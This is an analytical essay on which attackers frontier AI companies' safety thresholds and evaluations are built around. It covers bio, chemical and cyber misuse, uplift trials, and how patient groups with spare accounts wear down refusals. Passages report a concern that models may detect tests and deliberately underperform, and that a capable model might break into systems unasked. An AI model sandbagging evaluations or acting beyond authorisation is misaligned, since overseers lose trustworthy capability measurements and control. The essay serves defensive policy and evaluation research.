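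On November 24 the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency may have taken some weeks to recognize the pattern, or its two statements may describe different things, since the earlier one concerned newly discovered software flaws and these attacks mostly exploited old weaknesses. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks disabled services and others gave attackers a foothold for later use.

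Many of the attackers used agentic frameworks, programs that let an AI model plan and carry out a series of steps against a network. Security testers developed them for authorized work. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's judgment that the tools "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. They do make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Defenders can easily notice the frameworks, so better detection might account for part of the apparent rise.

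Japan has more concrete figures. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, the full month would have had about eight times as many reports as a spring month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but there may be fewer break-ins than reports, because a break-in at one shared supplier could lead many companies to file. On December 5, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been attacking critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

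None of this establishes whether individuals, gangs or governments are behind the rise, and no official appears to have published a breakdown. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the framework the NCSC considers most prominent at the moment. The NCSC attributes the lower costs largely to free frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, which are available to every type of attacker. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what attackers want, so the mix of motives may be much the same as before.

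### What investigators miss

A provider can see only what happens on its own service, so it can interrupt misuse but can't know how much continues elsewhere. When Anthropic closed the account behind the Malian surveillance platform, the platform kept working because it ran on local models. The Yemeni cell had already built simulation tools that did not need Claude. A China-based military researcher building software to choose air-defense targets, some in Taiwan, ran another model alongside Claude on an internal network.

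Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, which leaves no record with any provider. These models are also good enough for some of this work. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compared its own models with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. K3's typical error in working out where a photograph had been taken was 385 kilometers, compared with 384 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 37 for the stronger Mythos Preview. In simulations where the models wrote software to steer a drone into a vehicle, K3 succeeded in 1.6 percent of launches, Sonnet 5 in 0.7 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 20 percent. An attacker who switched from Opus 5 to K3 would do much worse on the drone task. Some of the accounts that Anthropic closed had been using Sonnet, though, and an attacker who switched from Sonnet 5 to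 K3 would lose little on either task.

Careless users are easier to catch. One operator linked to ShinyHunters exposed a server's address and several passwords. Anthropic notes that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, since better-trained attackers make each request look innocent. Its cases therefore probably underrepresent the most skilled users. Quiet individuals are also harder to find, because someone who asks a few questions about poisons over a month gives a company much less to notice than an operation that sends thousands of messages.

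Anthropic also has an interest in what it publishes. It argues in its report that companies should offer advanced AI abilities in biology only to verified users and that Chinese competitors have copied its models, and both arguments favor its own policies or business. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence because only the company has the users' conversations. But some cases have independent support. Researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group tipped Anthropic off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and Microsoft had separately described a method that the Russian spies used.

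It has become harder to tell whether one person or a team is behind an operation. Investigators used to treat large scale or technical skill as a sign of a well-funded group, but Anthropic now considers that unreliable. Accounts are also a poor guide. One account that drafted a poxvirus grant application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, and two Iranian security units had 16 accounts between them. An attacker using stolen access appears to be the company it was stolen from.

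Even when investigators identify people, they may not know whom the work is for. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese-speaking users who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. They used AI agents to look for flaws in security products and collected military documents of the kind that Chinese intelligence would want. But the only networks they broke into by hand belonged to Chinese victims, which a government team would have little reason to attack. They could have been contractors, criminals or students building a reputation, and each possibility would put them in a different category of attacker.

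## Which attackers company thresholds and tests are designed around

Investigators often can't tell what kind of attacker is behind an account, so AI companies have to decide in advance which kinds to prepare for. They write these decisions into safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds, and test new models against those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such a framework. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind matter most because these companies make the strongest public models.

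### Thresholds in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

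A model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, if it could enable a well-resourced team to develop and use a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise make that possible. The weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. Aum Shinrikyo had more than enough money to fit this description, but probably lacked the scientists.

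OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI uses "novice" for anyone with a basic relevant technical background (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*), so these novices may know more than the beginners in most laboratory trials. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

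OpenAI defines its cyber levels by what a model can do, not by who is using it. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

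Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, defined its CBRN threshold as giving "low to medium resourced actors" help that adds expected harm "at severe scale". Its cyber threshold required the same scale of harm but did not specify an attacker. Version 3.1 (2026), published in April, covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as forms of misuse, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind (2025) also added a new kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some of these fields.

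| Company | Biological and chemical: lower threshold | Biological and chemical: higher threshold | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Individuals or groups with basic technical training | A well-resourced team that lacks a leading specialist | No threshold |
| OpenAI | Anyone with basic relevant training | An expert, or the model working alone | Two thresholds, no attacker specified |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Actors with low to medium resources | None | One threshold, no attacker specified |

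The companies also set their harm thresholds very high. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Halabja would qualify, but no known chemical, biological or cyber attack by a non-state attacker would. A developer could therefore correctly judge a model to be below the thresholds even if the model helped with attacks like most of those in the historical record.

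OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its models with the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a company cannot excuse each new model by saying that the previous one was nearly as helpful. But they do not measure how much a model adds to the other tools available today, so someone with access to a good open-weight model might gain little from a new model that had crossed a threshold.

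### How the wording has changed since 2023

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI governance documents, summarizes Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, as requiring stricter safeguards for models that could help develop CBRN weapons. That policy did not describe the attacker's training. The October 2024 version was the first to refer to people with basic technical backgrounds. In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop CBRN weapons. Neither of its current chemical and biological thresholds mentions states. Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold again in May 2026 to better match the threat it had in mind.

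The change from helping a program to replacing an expert may have made the threshold harder to cross. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which might have been enough to cross the threshold under the 2025 wording.

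According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels, from low to critical. A model counted as medium if it helped existing experts create a known weapon, and as high if it helped someone with introductory training do so or helped an expert develop a new threat. The 2025 version removed the low and medium levels. A model that makes it easier for a trained biologist to produce a known pathogen now crosses no threshold unless it also helps novices. In Righetti's model, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the lone-actor risk without AI, so this is a significant gap.

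Google DeepMind also began with separate levels for amateurs and experts. Its first framework, from May 2024, covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and risks from autonomous models, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. One biological level concerned amateurs developing known threats, another concerned people with doctorates developing new ones, and a cyber level concerned amateurs carrying out severe attacks. In February 2025 it replaced the two biological levels with a single one for attackers with few resources, and that September it added attackers with moderate resources.

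All three companies have removed a description of a more capable attacker at some point. Anthropic dropped state programs, OpenAI dropped experts making known weapons, and Google DeepMind dropped experts making new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from their main thresholds.

### Whom the companies protect against

Anthropic's security plans cover some attackers that its weapons thresholds do not mention. For models that cross CB-2, it recommends that developers provide security roughly equivalent to what RAND calls Security Level 4, which should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable hacking institutions. The policy therefore covers states mainly as possible thieves of a model.

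For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make sure no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It recommends the same for a developer's own staff, up to the chief executive.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to them on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections at both weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These protections are the filters, access rules and security controls that Anthropic introduced with novices in mind. At CB-2, the company promises to extend protections at least this strong to more kinds of use. A well-funded team might therefore face much the same safeguards as a student, although it could put far more effort into getting past them,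 as Boko Haram's specialist units did.

### Biological and chemical tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for High biological capability from those for Critical. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had reached only High for biological and chemical weapons. In OpenAI's terms, the models can help a person with basic training create a known threat, but they have not been shown to help an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

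OpenAI began treating its models as High when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 that May. Neither decision required a trial showing that novices succeed, so the disappointing laboratory results from that summer do not contradict them.

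Most of the routine tests give the model itself questions and prediction tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life scientists, lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical". Four concern laboratory protocols, troubleshooting, knowledge of biological risks and virology. These are most informative about the help a novice could get, because a model that can explain why an experiment failed might replace a colleague the novice doesn't have. The other four include predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Such predictions are more useful to a trained team that can make the altered protein and test it.

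All eight tests concern biology, despite the heading. There are almost no public tests for chemical weapons, apart from the few expert ratings Anthropic collected, although organized groups have used these weapons most.

OpenAI has also tried tests that say more about experts and organizations. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three of them:

- Bio-Probe asks a model to predict whether experiments will support particular hypotheses. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers.
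- EUREKA-Bench asks a model to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and graders score the accuracy and the novelty of each method separately.
- A test by Sequitur Research has a model run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, including recovering from mistakes, with no human guidance after the start.

The Sequitur simulation assumes an advanced, well-resourced laboratory, which a lone actor would usually be less able to supply than a state or a rich organization. OpenAI has not decided what score would be worrying, so the test can measure progress from one model to the next but cannot yet establish that a model has crossed a threshold.

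For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to seek dangerous ideas from a version of the model without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialized knowledge who was just starting to look for ideas. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. It is hard to tell which kind of attacker this exercise represents, because experts were playing novices. They might have recognized a dangerous idea that a novice would overlook, but their simple prompts may have drawn out less than an expert could by pressing the model. The sample of two experts is also very small.

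Mowshowitz worries that models may recognize tests and deliberately do badly on them. Low scores, which the Critical judgment depends on, would then be weaker evidence that a model cannot help an expert. Mowshowitz still doubts that GPT-6.2 deserves a Critical rating for biology, but is not confident.

Outside testers have little time to do more. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. Eighteen days is enough for question sets and checks on refusals, but the Active Site laboratory trial took a whole summer. SecureBio found no distinct step change in biological ability. Versions of the model with the full safeguards refused requests for help with evading screening throughout, but an early version with the separate biological filters turned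 off rarely did. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

Anthropic has moved its attention to more capable attackers, partly because it considers the novice question settled. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, with some uncertainty about CB-2. MCNAIR, which reviewed that decision from outside, says Anthropic now focuses on whether its models can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. Anthropic's exercises with biologists, pairs and small teams all serve this purpose. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026.

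### Cyber tests

Cyber tests mostly measure what a model can do by itself. The simplest are puzzles in which the model breaks into a deliberately weak program. In others, it has to find or exploit flaws in real software, or take over a simulated network, which requires many steps in the right order. OpenAI used all three kinds in 2025. Simulated networks often have nobody defending them, so success on one does not show that a model could stay hidden in the network of a bank or a ministry.

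OpenAI rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber. It then announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out Critical for its next model. It confirmed the Critical rating in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that September and gave GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the same rating in November.

The rating is the same for every user, but what the model adds depends on who is using it. Someone with no hacking skill would gain abilities that used to require years of practice, while a government or an experienced gang would mostly gain speed and scale. OpenAI's published tests don't compare these gains, and nobody has published a controlled trial of a model this strong with hackers of different abilities.

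OpenAI distinguishes between users when it decides whom to help. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would first give the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers and then expand access for defenders. It also trained the model to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. Some of its precautions treat the model itself as a possible attacker. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorized actions even when OpenAI's staff are using the model, because a model that can break into systems without guidance might do so without anyone asking.

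Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but the company still runs cyber tests and limits access. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on developing exploits. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organizations it has vetted. Vetting probably hinders a lone outsider more than a criminal group that can steal a vetted customer's account.

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which are lower scores that prompt a closer look before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold in 2025, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level.

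### Government tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute publishes some of its results on chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. It has compared biological plans that non-experts wrote with and without AI, and it sorts cyber tasks by the skill they require, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert. These distinctions make its results easier to match to a type of attacker than a company's single benchmark score is. The institute has also run AI agents on simulated corporate networks. The GPT-6.2 card includes the institute's findings on the model's own misbehavior.

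In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, became responsible for leading unclassified tests in June 2025. Its priorities were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Other agencies do classified work. For example, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic to test Claude for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic does not publish the results.

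Testing uplift for a state program almost requires classified information. Testers would need to know what the state can already do, and intelligence agencies hold most of that knowledge. Testers might also need real weapons designs to check a model's answers. A lack of public results is therefore weak evidence that nobody has run such tests.

### Coverage by type of attacker

The table below combines the companies' tests with the published trials. "Tested" means researchers compared how people of that type performed on realistic tasks with and without AI. "Partly tested" covers written plans, expert opinion, tests of the model alone, and trials with much weaker models.

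| Attacker | Biological | Chemical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice or person with basic training | Tested, including in a laboratory | Partly tested: a few experts' ratings | Partly tested: a 2024 trial with a weak model |
| Trained specialist acting alone | Partly tested: written plans only | Partly tested: a few experts' ratings | Partly tested: AI agents compared with professionals |
| Small cell | Partly tested: planning by teams of three | Not publicly tested | Partly tested: model alone |
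| Organized group | Partly tested: short team exercises and simulated laboratory work | Not publicly tested | Partly tested: model alone on simulated networks |
| State program | Not publicly tested | Not publicly tested | Partly tested: model alone on well-protected software |
| Insider | Not publicly tested | Not publicly tested | Not publicly tested |

The claim that companies concentrate on individuals is mostly true of the participants in biological tests, since only novices have taken part in the laboratory trials, but it is less true of the thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI both consider the novice threshold crossed, so their open decisions in biology concern expert teams, experts and models working alone. The strongest public evidence is therefore about novices, and the evidence on the decisions these two companies still have to make is much more limited.

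The claim fits cyber poorly, because the companies' cyber tests measure the model rather than its user. One advantage is that a test of a model on a protected network is relevant to every type of attacker. But the formula for added risk depends on how much each type's chance of success rises, and the cyber tests don't measure this for any type. Biological trials measure it only for novices.

Insiders are missing from all three columns. Anthropic's rules about insiders cover its own staff, who might misuse or steal a model, but not the staff of a laboratory, chemical plant or bank. A relevant test would give trained staff their usual equipment and access, and measure whether AI helped them do something they could not already do.

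## Arguments over whether evaluations target the wrong attackers

The only published laboratory uplift trials have used novices, and some security specialists think this leaves out more dangerous attackers. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, call the field "overly focused" on a lone terrorist with a virus. Hersman is a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson works on biotechnology and AI at a British think tank. They think terrorist groups and states get too little attention, as do chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person.

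Their complaint about attackers is separate from their complaint about weapons. A company could test whole teams of virologists and still learn little about chemical weapons, because making a nerve agent takes different steps from making a virus. The complaint about weapons still holds, since companies publish almost no tests of how much their models help with chemistry. The complaint about attackers needs updating, because Anthropic and OpenAI now treat the novice question in biology as settled and are still deciding about experts and expert teams, although the trials do not yet reflect that change.

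Hersman and Nelson open with a 2023 briefing beside the White House, to which Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a box of test tubes. The tubes held ingredients that someone could have assembled into something capable of causing a pandemic, and Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Because he had the training to tell a good recipe from a bad one, the episode is a reason to test experts but only weak evidence that a novice would have got as far.

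They also warn that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Aum Shinrikyo, the best-known group to try both, did so in the reverse order, starting with biological weapons in 1990 and turning to sarin after they failed. Companies still have good reason to watch for smaller misuse, because doing so can identify dangerous users whatever weapon they choose next.

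Hersman and Nelson blame part of the gap on secrecy. Companies lack intelligence about what states and terrorists can do, and governments lack the companies' knowledge of their own models and suspicious users. They propose partnerships that bring together people from both sides who hold security clearances. Anthropic's work with the US government to test its models for nuclear risks is a narrow version of this.

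### Doubts about the threat itself

*The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni's reply to Hersman and Nelson, is as skeptical of the threat from groups as of the threat from individuals. Mauroni grants that a model without safeguards could help someone handle, grow and store a dangerous organism. But it would not provide the right strain or a working way to spread it, which Mauroni considers the big obstacles. Mauroni argues that an angry loner could more easily buy a rifle, and asks for the name of one existing terrorist group that wants a biological weapon.

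The two obstacles matter more for anthrax than for a contagious virus. Scientists can build some viruses from DNA without a sample, and a contagious disease spreads by itself once it takes hold. Mauroni's argument therefore does not apply to much of the scenario that worries Righetti. However, Montague's objection that nobody can tell in advance whether a new virus would spread still applies.

*Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2026) partly answers the challenge "Name one." After 9/11, US forces in Afghanistan found al-Qaeda's plans for chemical weapons, laboratories for chemical and biological research, and evidence of ties to Pakistani nuclear scientists. Harmouch concludes that the group's interest was real. But these finds are 25 years old, and they show more about al-Qaeda's ambitions than about its ability. The Islamic State is a more recent example for chemical weapons, but it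 is much harder to name a current group that wants a contagious disease.

American officials have a poor record of guessing which attacker to fear. Before 9/11, senior members of the Bush administration worried more about states such as Iraq than about al-Qaeda. The anthrax letters sent after 9/11 carried Islamist slogans and seemed to show that foreign terrorists had biological weapons, but the FBI eventually blamed a scientist at a US Army laboratory. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly on the false belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons he might give to al-Qaeda. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians. They also helped bring former officials of Saddam's government together with al-Qaeda's fighters, who set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. The explosions, rather than the gas, apparently caused the deaths in those attacks.

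These mistakes are a reason not to rely on only one threat model, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Officials in 2003 were wrong about what Iraq possessed and intended, whereas the current dispute is about how much a new tool would help people who already want to attack.

CSIS suggests that so few groups have tried because terrorist organizations are usually cautious about technology. A failed experiment wastes money, exposes members and embarrasses the group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Groups do adopt tools that others have shown to work, as the Pakistan-based Lashkar-e-Taiba did in 2023 when it used a drone to drop a member into Punjab. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* similarly finds limited evidence that generative AI tools significantly improve terrorists' abilities.

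If groups avoid chemical and biological weapons because these weapons tend to fail, an AI system that made failure less likely would make an attempt more attractive. So far, though, the evidence from Boko Haram is that groups use AI to improve the weapons they already have.

### The case for testing individuals

Righetti chose to study lone wolves, reasoning that the least able attackers have the most to gain from AI. As support, Righetti cites a 2024 assessment by Rose and colleagues, which estimated the chance that different attackers could already succeed with a pandemic pathogen at 0 to 5 percent for novices, 40 to 50 percent for somewhat capable groups, and 55 to 75 percent for highly skilled individuals.

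These estimates don't make a strong case for concentrating on novices. If AI raised a capable group's chance from 45 to 60 percent, that 15-point gain would exceed the 10 points that Righetti's threshold requires for science graduates. The figure for groups may also be too high, since Aum had a trained virologist and ample money but failed with much simpler organisms. If so, groups have more room to improve than Righetti assumed.

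The better argument for focusing evaluations on individuals is that there are so many of them. Righetti counts about 20 million science graduates with enough money, while very few organizations have ever sought a biological weapon. Individuals may also be more willing to use a contagious one. CSIS points out that even a brutal organization has supporters it does not want to infect, and sees a bigger danger in cults and in people who simply want mass death. The FBI classifies some of these people as "nihilistic violent extremists".

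Some biosecurity researchers think most of the future risk comes from attackers with few resources. For catastrophes that would kill a substantial fraction of humanity, one informal breakdown attributes about 80 percent of the risk to non-state attackers, about 15 percent to state programs, and about 5 percent to accidents by well-meaning scientists. The reasoning is that many people would want to cause such a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, while a government would be more likely to lose control of such a weapon than to use it on purpose. These numbers are guesses. They also combine individuals with organized groups, so they support worrying about non-state attackers in general but not lone attackers in particular.

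Righetti chose contagious weapons because weapons that don't spread would need to kill more than 100 people in each of more than ten attacks a year to cause 1,000 expected deaths. The exception is anthrax released from an aircraft. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that such an attack on Washington could kill 130,000 to 3 million people. It would take about 20,000 times as much anthrax as the 2001 letters contained. Righetti thinks only a group with considerable resources could produce that much, which supports Hersman and Nelson's argument.

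Another argument is that it makes sense for a company to test for misuse by the attackers its refusals can stop. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defense. According to the analysis, governments and companies may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly have to deter a state.

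But companies also use evaluations to decide whether to publish a model's weights, whom to give special access and what to tell governments, and those decisions affect every type of attacker. Organized groups fall between the two cases. They cannot build a leading model, but they can work around refusals and are harder to deter than a government. Open-weight models weaken the argument further, even for individuals. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on one popular sharing site in May 2026, although most are probably far weaker than the best commercial systems.

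### Past damage and added damage

Past death tolls are a poor guide to how many deaths AI would add when the deadliest attackers already have what they need. A developer that used death tolls alone to decide which attackers its evaluations should cover would start with governments.

The historical record is more useful for estimating who will attempt an attack. It includes many cases of organized groups with chemical weapons but almost none of individuals with contagious weapons.

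Aum could not restart its damaged sarin plant, and the Islamic State made poor-quality mustard agent and then lost several of its specialists. Both groups had shown that they would use chemical weapons, and expert advice might have eased these problems. This is a better argument for designing evaluations around groups than any that Hersman and Nelson give.

The case for focusing evaluations on organized groups has limits, because few groups that might attempt a catastrophic attack exist at any time and nobody knows which will be next. Sandberg and Nelson also found that organizations lose their advantage over individuals if AI removes enough of the steps in an attack for everyone.

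### Whether a novice trial covers a patient group

A model too weak to help a novice may still be dangerous in the hands of an experienced team, which may need help with only one step.

Suppose an attack has six steps and a model raises the chance of completing one of them from 10 to 90 percent. For a novice who completes each of the other five steps 10 percent of the time, the chance of completing the whole attack rises from one in a million to nine in a million. A trial of a few hundred novices would almost certainly record no successes with or without AI, so the model would look harmless. For a team that completes each of the other steps 90 percent of the time, the chance rises from about 6 percent to 53 percent. Researchers can partly avoid mistaking such a model for a harmless one by recording success at each step, as they did in the Active Site trial.

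Patient attackers pose a similar problem for safeguards. If refusals stop 99 percent of attempts to get a useful answer, someone who gives up after ten attempts has about a 10 percent chance of getting one. A group that makes 300 attempts has about a 95 percent chance, as long as the attempts are independent and the company does not close the group's accounts. Closing accounts helps most against people who have only one, and Boko Haram's specialists had spare accounts.

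*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release. It warns that tests with one user and one session may underestimate what an organized adversary can do, and that cheap tests may underestimate what a well-funded one can do. It recommends that testers match their effort to draw out a model's abilities to the skill of the attacker they have in mind. They would also give the model whatever that attacker already knows, so that it does not fail at a step the attacker could do unaided.

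This would change how developers read a low score. A tester who spends a few hundred dollars on a model has learned roughly what an impatient amateur could get from it. If the developer is worried about a group with a million dollars, the result is only a lower bound on what that group could get.

### AI agents in place of staff

CSIS writes that AI "does not replace organizational infrastructure", but also that it may let smaller actors do tasks that once took larger organizations. Both can be true because AI agents can replace some of an organization's labor and specialist advice, but not its money, a safe place to work, people to do laboratory work, or a business with a plausible reason to buy chemicals.

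How far agents narrow the gap between a person and a group therefore depends on the attack. The French-speaking activist who broke into at least 14 organizations needed mainly labor and software, so agents could do most of what a team would have done. The Hawaiian nightclub attackers relied on a termite company, which an agent would not have replaced.

Working with AI agents may also be less risky for an attacker than working with people. Informants exposed the Rajneeshees and the Minnesota Patriots Council, but an attacker who works only with software has no accomplices who could go to the police. The AI company may notice the misuse, but not if the attacker runs an open-weight model.

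People also help each other keep going, and Righetti expected most would-be virus makers to give up within months. An AI agent could make the work shorter and less lonely, but the attacker would still need to stay committed. Nobody has measured whether AI agents affect that commitment.

The number of people involved is therefore a poor way to classify attackers for testing. One person with AI agents, money and a private laboratory may be more dangerous than ten people without them. It would be more useful for developers to describe the attacker in each test by skill, budget, time and access to materials, and to say whether other people or AI agents supply the labor.

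### Insiders

Hersman and Nelson do not mention insiders, although an insider is the leading suspect in the deadliest biological attack by a non-state actor since 1990. Anthropic argues that companies should offer advanced biological abilities only to verified users, but a scientist at a government laboratory would easily pass that check. Stricter rules for the public could therefore increase insiders' share of the remaining risk.

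The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that insiders can bypass authorization and monitoring, which makes safeguards inside the model less effective. It also predicts that AI will mostly give experts speed and breadth in their own field, and that it may help experts from a neighboring field cross into it. A useful test would therefore ask trained laboratory staff to do harmless work just outside their specialty. Thousands of laboratories employ suitable people, so the test would need few participants with unusual skills.

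AI probably adds little for an insider who already knows how to make the weapon, because such a person lacks only the wish to use it. Mauroni would rather spend money on standard laboratory security than on AI models, which is probably right for this kind of attacker.

### What separate results would cost and reveal

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends that developers report uplift separately for each relevant user group and level of expertise. It also recommends that trials measure five abilities separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. It argues that results for one group do not transfer to another. People with some university training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A state may gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement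 could matter more if the state has specialists, private data and automated laboratories.

The proposal would make gaps in the evidence easier to see, because a developer that had tested only novices would have to leave the rows for specialists, teams and insiders blank. A single average can hide that a model helps one group a great deal and another not at all.

The main obstacle is cost. Repeating the Active Site trial with novices, science graduates and laboratory specialists would take about 72,000 hours of participants' time. Testing teams would cost less than rerunning that trial with teams in place of individuals if researchers looked only for large effects. With 23 teams in each half of a trial, they would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20 to 60 percent. Teams of five would mean 230 people and about 36,000 hours. At an illustrative $50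 an hour, participants' time would cost $1.8 million, and laboratory costs would be extra. A large AI company could easily afford the $1.8 million. Detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent would take nearly 3,000 people.

Researchers could add 23 individuals who each have a set of AI agents and compare them with the teams that have no AI. This would directly test whether agents can replace staff. If the individuals matched the teams on computer work but fell behind in the laboratory, developers would know which parts of an organization still matter.

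No such trial would reproduce fear of arrest, loyalty to a leader or the need to buy materials unnoticed. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk. Better trials would narrow that gap but not close it.

### Biology

For contagious diseases, individuals are a reasonable main concern. They far outnumber organized groups, they may have no supporters to protect, and the disease can spread without an organization. The main weakness of current trials is that participants lack training. Anthropic and OpenAI already assume that their strongest models can help people with basic training, so another trial of beginners would change few decisions. Trials of trained biologists working in a laboratory, first alone and then in small teams, would be more informative. In Righetti's model,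 biology PhDs account for most of the risk that exists without AI.

Organized groups and states deserve more attention for anthrax and other agents that do not spread between people, because a very large attack with them would need industrial production. All five disclosed cases of worrying biological research using Claude involved working scientists, and Kaelber (2026) notes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the users had hidden which countries they were in. Company tests should cover users like these even though refusals may not stop them.

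### Chemistry

Hersman and Nelson are right about chemical weapons. Organized groups have used them repeatedly and have failed at tasks where expert help might matter, yet the public evidence on uplift consists of ratings by a few experts.

The likely toll of chemical attacks does not justify moving most of the evaluation effort from pandemics to chemistry. Even on the low estimate of attempts, Righetti's model has AI adding about 400 deaths a year from epidemics. START's known deaths from other chemical and biological attacks come to about 16 a year, so AI would have to make those attacks about 26 times as deadly to add as many. The past average may understate the danger, because one very large attack could exceed it many times over. Still, there has been so little testing in chemistry that a first trial would be very useful. Teams of chemists and engineers could run a harmless industrial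 process with and without AI, and researchers could measure how well they recover when the process breaks down.

### Cyber

The complaint that evaluations target the wrong attackers is weakest for cyberattacks, because developers test the model itself, regardless of who might use it. Trials that compare novices with experts would be less useful there than in biology.

Attackers still gain from AI in different ways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines its scenarios partly by the type of attacker and target, and includes only those in which AI would noticeably raise the chance of success, the number of attacks, or the strength of the defenses an attacker can overcome.

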